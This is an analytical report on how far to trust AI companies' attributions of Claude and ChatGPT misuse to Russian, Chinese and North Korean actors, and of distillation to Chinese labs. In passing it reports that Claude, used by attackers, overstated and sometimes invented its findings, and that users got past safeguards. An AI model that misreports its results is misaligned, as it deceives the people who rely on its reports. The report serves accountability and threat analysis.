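Outsiders have much more evidence to check in the case of GTG-20006, which Anthropic disclosed in the same September report. The actor used Claude in operations against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and companies in the drone industry. Anthropic identified one operator as a Russian speaker with the handle "JackPoterz". It said its attribution was consistent with public reporting that linked the actor to Midnight Blizzard, which the US and UK governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. Martin (2026) noted in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that Anthropic had published indicators of compromise that security teams could use.

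Anthropic pointed to a report that Microsoft (2026) published on 31 July about a campaign it calls CaptiveCrunch. The hackers interfered with Wi-Fi networks at hotels and similar venues to reach travellers' devices and accounts. Microsoft listed domain names, server addresses and file hashes, with the date it first saw each one. Anthropic's account also includes hotel Wi-Fi, fake software updates and the theft of access to Microsoft 365 accounts. Microsoft found malware installed as "Cloud Sync Service", and Anthropic's list of the actor's malware includes "CloudSyncSvc". Together with the other similarities, the similar names make it very likely that the companies were describing the same operation, though such a bland name would prove little by itself.

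Microsoft and Anthropic did not work independently. Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for collaborating on its investigation, and Anthropic later cited Microsoft. Each company had its own records, but neither said which conclusions it had reached before hearing from the other. Their agreement is good evidence that the operation happened as described, but it should not count as two separate judgements that Midnight Blizzard was responsible.

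To support that judgement, Microsoft cited technical similarities to another part of Midnight Blizzard, how the hackers extracted email, their approaches through commercial messaging apps and their choice of victims. The published indicators cannot show whether the SVR was in charge. To conclude that it was, the reader has to accept both Microsoft's link to Midnight Blizzard and the governments' attribution of Midnight Blizzard to the SVR.

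ReliaQuest, another security firm, reported on part of the campaign a week before Microsoft did. According to SecurityBrief UK, ReliaQuest noticed that the campaign resembled an earlier operation by APT28, the group linked to Russian military intelligence, but declined to attribute it to APT28 because it found no direct technical links. Microsoft also saw similarities to that operation but attributed the campaign to a group under a different Russian service. ReliaQuest's report therefore supports Microsoft's claim that the campaign existed, but not its claim about which service was behind it.

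### Chinese hackers and the Chinese state

Anthropic was more cautious about GTG-10007, a group of Chinese-speaking operators who probably live in Changsha, Hunan. It identified two of them as undergraduates at a university in the province. One had interned at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin. The group targeted roughly fifty organisations and surveyed foreign government networks. It also ran an automated system that collected public documents, including American military ones. Anthropic considered this collection in line with state intelligence priorities.

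The operators' location and many of their targets would fit a state operation. But they carried out hands-on intrusions only against victims inside China, an odd choice for a foreign espionage service. They could have been contractors, freelancers hoping to sell what they found, or students building a portfolio for employers. Anthropic called the activity espionage but named no state sponsor. This case seems to weaken Klein's argument from the targets of GTG-1002, because people who want to work for a state, or sell to one, have reason to be interested in the same targets as the state.

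Anthropic says that sophistication is no longer a reliable signal of who is behind an operation, because AI models supply much of the labour and expertise that only well-funded groups could once afford. GTG-10007, for example, found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product, work that used to require scarce specialists. In another of Anthropic's cases, a lone French-speaking hacktivist gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets. The hacktivist used stolen keys to Anthropic's service, which complicated the investigation because the activity appeared under the names of legitimate customers.

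By this reasoning, the scale and professionalism of GTG-1002 are poor evidence of state backing. Anthropic had already warned in its report on that campaign that less experienced and less resourced groups might now be able to mount attacks on a similar scale.

The September report is also more precise about employers. One Chinese-speaking user tried to recruit informants in Syria to report on Uyghur armed units. Anthropic had low confidence that this user was a contractor for Chinese state security rather than a state agency acting directly. It had medium confidence that another user, who produced briefings on dissidents, was a contractor with government clients. A third user disclosed being an information security officer for the Chinese state. Readers can't check most of the evidence for these judgements, but they can see that Anthropic was surer of a connection to China than of who employed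 the user.

### Matching records across organisations

An attribution is more believable when another organisation has its own records of the same actor. For example, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes Chinese-language users who drafted phishing emails and worked on malware before OpenAI closed their accounts. At least one account was registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. The activity overlapped with that of hackers whom two security firms track, Volexity as UTA0388 and Proofpoint under a different name.

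Volexity had studied these hackers from the outside. According to The Stack, it concluded with high confidence that they used language models, partly because of the speed and variety of their campaigns and some nonsensical decisions. It also published indicators. OpenAI cited Volexity's work, so it knew what to look for, but checking whether an email address matches takes no judgment, which makes a match far better evidence than a general similarity in targets. The match connects a ChatGPT account to the hackers but doesn't show who employs them. OpenAI said only that their work had the hallmarks of operations that serve Chinese intelligence.

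In the same report, OpenAI linked an influence operation that Anthropic had exposed earlier in 2025 to the actor behind "A2Z", an operation OpenAI had disrupted the year before. OpenAI said the detail in Anthropic's report made the connection possible. It did not publish the matching evidence, but it had its own records from before Anthropic's disclosure, so its finding does more than repeat Anthropic's. The finding supports the view that the same actor ran both operations, but it does not identify a government behind them, and Anthropic describes the network it exposed as a commercial service that sold influence.

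Outside investigators can supply information that isn't in chat logs. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russia's Wagner Group, tipped off Anthropic about a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. Anthropic says that the project's reporting independently confirmed the identities of the people involved. Anthropic linked the user to Politology, which it describes as Wagner's influence branch, and called the operation "state-directed". It does not say that the project also confirmed that Russia directed the work.

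Google can compare records of Gemini use with evidence from break-ins because it also owns Mandiant, whose investigators respond to them. If a group asks Gemini for help with a piece of malware and Mandiant later finds that malware on a victim's computer, Google can connect the two. In February 2026, Google's threat intelligence group published an *AI Threat Tracker* on adversaries' use of AI, which Mahmood (2026) cited in testimony to Congress. A match between Gemini records and a break-in would be stronger evidence than prompts alone, but it would still be one company's judgement. Outsiders could check it only if Google published the traces or a victim came forward.

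### North Korean IT workers

Governments have published evidence about one kind of misuse that AI companies also report. North Koreans use false identities to get remote IT jobs at foreign companies, and their earnings help fund the North Korean government. US prosecutors have charged workers and their helpers, and the Treasury has sanctioned people and companies involved. In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman of Arizona to more than eight years in prison for hosting laptops that made such workers appear to be in the United States.

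A conviction is stronger evidence than an indictment or sanctions because prosecutors have to prove their case or obtain a guilty plea. An indictment is an accusation, and sanctions reflect a government's judgement, sometimes based on classified evidence. Together, these actions leave little doubt that the scheme exists.

Court records describe a North Korean scheme to get jobs under false identities, but they do not show that a particular ChatGPT account belonged to it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes accounts associated with "suspected deceptive employment campaigns" but says the company could not determine the users' nationality. Their behaviour resembled the North Korean scheme, but people elsewhere also invent CVs and cheat in job interviews. To connect an account to a court case, an investigator would need to find the same specific detail, such as an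 email address or a false identity, in both the court records and OpenAI's records.

OpenAI was similarly careful in its October report about a group of Korean-language hackers, writing that it could not independently attribute their activity. The activity overlapped with a campaign against South Korean diplomatic missions that the security firm Trellix had described, and the language, working hours and subjects all fitted what researchers know about North Korean hackers. But South Koreans share the language and one of the two time zones OpenAI mentioned, and OpenAI found no evidence that its models had generated the malware in the Trellix campaign.

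## How to weigh the interests of accuser and accused

AI companies benefit when people believe their reports about foreign states, and many critics dismiss the reports for that reason. The companies' interests can influence which cases they publish and how they describe them, even when the facts are right.

### What a company gains by naming a state

A report that Chinese spies chose Claude for an ambitious operation also advertises Claude. It gives lawmakers a reason to restrict models that anyone can download and run, because no company can close a spy's account on those. Many of those models compete with Anthropic's products. The report also presents Anthropic as a national asset against China, which helps if it wants export controls, government contracts or permission to build. These incentives can affect reports even if nobody lies, because staff decide which cases to publish and when,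 and whether to write "contractor" or "state-sponsored" when the evidence could support either.

LeCun made the regulatory part of this argument about GTG-1002. "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture," he wrote, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees* (2025). Regulatory capture means that rules come to serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. LeCun thought the aim was to have open-source models "regulated out of existence". Meta, where he then worked, let anyone download its Llama models and would have suffered from such rules. These interests do not prove either LeCun or Anthropic wrong.

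Arnaud Bertrand, a commentator on X, called the claim about China "obvious propaganda". He gave Claude the report and asked whether it contained any proof that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. Claude said it did not, but the report would lack such proof whether the company was protecting its sources or spreading propaganda.

Disclosure also has a downside for the company, because customers, regulators and investors learn from each report that criminals and spies have used its product. WDBO, a Florida radio station, noted that Anthropic published its September 2026 report while planning to sell shares to the public, and two days after one of its researchers announced his resignation over the industry's conduct. A company that cared only about its image might have waited to publish a report whose cases included a request for help making a virus more harmful.

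Still, a company can report only the misuse it caught, so every case also shows its safeguards working. Anthropic added that none of the misuse involved its most powerful models, Fable and Mythos, except for one case of distillation. This claim suits the company's interests, and outsiders cannot check it.

David Agranovich, who has directed Meta's work against covert operations, warns that firms will stop sharing their findings if nobody encourages or requires them to. This is a good reason to reward disclosure or make it compulsory, but it isn't a reason to believe any particular claim.

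### Chinese accounts and American data centres

OpenAI needs data centres, and in June 2026 it reported that Chinese accounts were trying to turn Americans against them. Users in a cluster it called "Data Center Bandwagon" asked ChatGPT in Simplified Chinese for short comments and images about rising electricity bills. For example, they requested comic strips about a power grid operator's capacity auction, based on a real local news story. Accounts posing as Americans posted the results on X alongside links to genuine articles.

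OpenAI judged that the operators probably worked on the social media team of a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. It had read work reports that the users edited or uploaded, including one on how to keep fake Facebook accounts from being detected. The same users tried to harass Chinese dissidents abroad, including Li Ying. A company interested only in American electricity prices would have no reason to do that, so the mixture of targets supports the idea of a government client. But OpenAI did not name the company or explain how it identified the clients. It claimed at most that the activity was state-linked, and did not claim that any government had ordered the posts about data centres.

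CyberScoop cautioned readers that OpenAI "is not a neutral party", but it also made the finding sound more certain than OpenAI had. It wrote that the content "was traced to" a company that held several contracts with regional governments, whereas OpenAI had written "likely".

OpenAI could have gained most by exaggerating the campaign's effect, but it found "no evidence of meaningful breakout". Ben Nimmo told reporters that the debate already existed and that he saw no sign the operation had succeeded. These statements are more credible because they run against the company's interest.

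OpenAI's interest is easier to see in how it framed the report. The second cluster, "Tech and Tariffs", also produced anti-Jewish tropes, attacks on dissidents and material against Israel. OpenAI could have led with any of these, but it put "AI debates in the US" in the title, and its announcement called AI infrastructure "a foundation of US technological leadership".

OpenAI was also a target in the second case. Accounts on X claimed that someone had compromised their ChatGPT data, which OpenAI said was false. None of these accounts appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so OpenAI used their public behaviour to connect them to the cluster. They repeatedly reposted the cluster's content, and accounts from both groups quoted the same unrelated post within hours of each other. That makes a shared operator plausible, although a network that sells reposts to several customers could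 look similar. OpenAI said it could not establish the operators' institutional affiliation, but it compared the campaign to earlier Chinese attacks on rare earth companies and pointed out that the campaign followed a Communist Party meeting that had made AI a priority. The timing adds little, since Chinese and American officials were arguing about technology throughout the period.

Others made much larger claims before OpenAI published anything, and WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) collects several. In May, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum attributed some of the opposition to "foreign-sourced dark money". Kevin O'Leary, an investor in a huge data centre planned for Utah, accused two local organisations of working for the Chinese government. Both denied it, and tax documents for one of them, Alliance for a Better Utah, showed revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, in line with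 the previous decade. In early June the chairman of the House energy committee asked for a briefing on Chinese influence.

These people alleged that China pays real American campaigners. OpenAI had found fake accounts that hardly anyone noticed, which is not evidence of such payments. A reader who saw only the headline could easily confuse the two.

Darren Linvill, who co-leads a team at Clemson University that tracks foreign influence campaigns, had looked for a coordinated Chinese effort against American data centres. "We haven't found much," he told reporters. Chinese bot networks were posting little about the subject, and state media seemed more interested in promoting China's own data centres. Linvill could not rule out secret payments to influencers, but thought China did not need them because the opponents were real people with real opinions. A Gallup poll had found that 71 per cent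 of Americans opposed building data centres in their communities. Linvill's findings are compatible with OpenAI's, since a small campaign with almost no audience is easy to miss, but they are strong evidence against the idea that China created the opposition.

### When the victim is a competitor

Accusations of distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, are different because the suspect is usually a rival company and the accuser is also the commercial victim. To prove its case, the accuser must show that certain accounts collected its model's answers, that they did so for a particular rival, and that the rival trained on those answers. The accuser can show the collection from its own logs, but those logs don't cover the training, which happens on someone else's computers.

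OpenAI has accused DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, since January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model. According to Just Security, researchers at Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI, had already seen people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek extract large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, the channel that lets other software query its models. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, spoke of "substantial evidence", but nobody can examine that evidence from his statement alone. Similarities between the models would not prove the accusation either, because ChatGPT's answers are widespread on the web and a developer can train on some of them without querying OpenAI.

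In February 2026 OpenAI took the accusation to the House committee on China in a memo titled "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI". Mahmood told the same committee that the memo described "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" for extracting American capabilities.

That month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. LawAI, a legal research institute, relied on those figures when it wrote that some Chinese developers appear to go well beyond ordinary practice, so its view does not corroborate the figures. Jacob Klein told Fox News, in *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, that the rivals' gains were "substantial", though Anthropic could not precisely quantify them.

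Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of the exchanges, less than 1 per cent, to DeepSeek. Lambert, who builds open models at the research institute Ai2, thought that so few would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model and that a small team had probably collected them without much of the company knowing. So even if Anthropic identified DeepSeek's accounts correctly, its figures are poor evidence that DeepSeek owed its success to Claude.

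Anthropic also had a policy position to defend. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) restated the company's support for export controls and argued that people had wrongly taken Chinese laboratories' progress as a sign that the controls were failing. If those laboratories had copied American models, their progress would no longer count against the controls.

Lambert accepts that some Chinese laboratories abuse American services, but he argues in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* (2026) that "distillation attacks" is a misleading name for jailbreaking and identity fraud, because much of the industry distils legitimately. Elon Musk, asked in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, answered "Partly." Lambert fears that Congress will in effect ban Chinese open models and do more harm to American researchers than to China. He has a stake in this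 too, since Ai2 has trained its own models partly on the outputs of others' models.

In a June 2026 letter, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign yet and urged lawmakers to "penalize bad behavior" by Chinese laboratories. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily produce.

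The average matters because China has a large grey market in access to American models. Resellers open accounts in bulk and route requests from students, professors, programmers and hobbyists through proxies called "transfer stations". Some also sell their customers' conversations to model developers. A pool of 25,000 accounts could therefore belong to a laboratory, or to a reseller with thousands of ordinary customers. If it belongs to a reseller, a laboratory might still train on Claude's answers without opening any accounts. The prompts could help distinguish these possibilities, especially if thousands of accounts were used to send one systematic set of questions.

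### What the US government added

The White House took up the accusation in April 2026, ahead of President Trump's trip to Beijing. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar claims earlier in the year. On 8 September the NSA, CISA and the FBI went further in a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. It names six companies, four of which Anthropic had already accused: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI.

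The agencies describe the campaigns as "likely with Chinese government awareness". This is a much weaker claim than state direction, since a government can know what a company is doing without having asked for it. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) found no direct evidence of state direction in the advisory and treated the claim of awareness as an inference. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* went further than the agencies, describing the practice as "tacitly encouraged" by Beijing.

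The advisory adds detail by listing the models each company allegedly targeted and the skills it wanted, and by describing how the companies disguised their requests. The NSA collects foreign intelligence and may know things that no AI company could, so its agreement deserves some weight. But the section on attribution contains no logs or account records. Elsewhere, according to SecureWorld, the agencies cite industry disclosures about networks of fraudulent accounts, so some of their evidence seems to have come from the industry making the accusations.

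Some of the detail is also wrong or badly described. The agencies write that DeepSeek drew on twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Their list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. R1 had been out since January. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, but in that case their dates are wrong. The mistake is a reason not to assume that a long, specific list has been verified, though it does not clear DeepSeek.

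### What a denial is worth

China has rejected the distillation claims each time without discussing the particulars. Its embassy in Washington called the April memo "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns*. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that after the September advisory, embassy spokesman Liu Chang dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. Mao Ning of the foreign ministry called them smears and credited China's progress to self-reliance. She did not address any of the allegations about individual companies, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

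Replies to claims that came only from an AI company are rarer. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) quotes a reply to OpenAI's account of the campaign against Takaichi. The reply begins, "I'm not familiar with what you mentioned". The coverage reviewed for this report includes no reply from Russia, Iran or North Korea to a particular AI company's claim.

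A government would deny an operation whether or not it had ordered it, so a denial barely changes the odds that the accusation is true. The same goes for silence, especially from a company that faces possible sanctions and whose lawyers may have told it to say nothing. A reply would carry more weight if others could check it. For instance, DeepSeek could let outside auditors inspect its training data, or China could arrest the hackers that an American company had named. Neither the ministry nor DeepSeek appears to have pointed out even the impossible dates in the advisory, which would have been easy to do.

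### Claims about how much AI helped

The companies' claims about how much their models help attackers have grown quickly. In February 2024 OpenAI said that its models offered hackers only "limited, incremental" help. In November 2025 Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work for GTG-1002. By September 2026, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), the company was saying that humans often oversaw attacks that AI largely carried out. In one case involving criminals, AI agents did nearly all the work of extracting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours.

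Measuring uplift, however, requires an estimate of what the same people would have achieved without the model, which Anthropic's percentage does not include. Ordinary software, for example, already does almost all the work of scanning a network, and hackers had it long before chatbots. Anthropic's claim also changed as people repeated it. Rohan Paul, an AI analyst quoted by IBTimes UK, wrote that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of "the hacking work", dropping the word "tactical" and with it the humans' part in choosing targets and approving decisions. Anthropic also reported that Claude had overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the full report makes the model look less capable than the headline figure does.

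Independent testing now makes the general claim hard to dismiss as hype. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a simulated company network built by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The network was small and had no active defenders, so the result does not show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

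The test is weaker evidence about what happened in 2025, because Mythos Preview, the first model to succeed, did so seven months after Anthropic detected GTG-1002. But GTG-1002 had human operators to guide the model, and it broke into only a handful of its targets. The test is therefore compatible with Anthropic's account but does not confirm the percentage Anthropic gave.

A test of a model also cannot identify the person who used it. A criminal or a student who got past the safeguards could use a capable model in the same way as an intelligence service. Even if a test reproduced everything Claude reportedly did for GTG-1002, investigators would still need account records, servers or other evidence to connect the operators to China.
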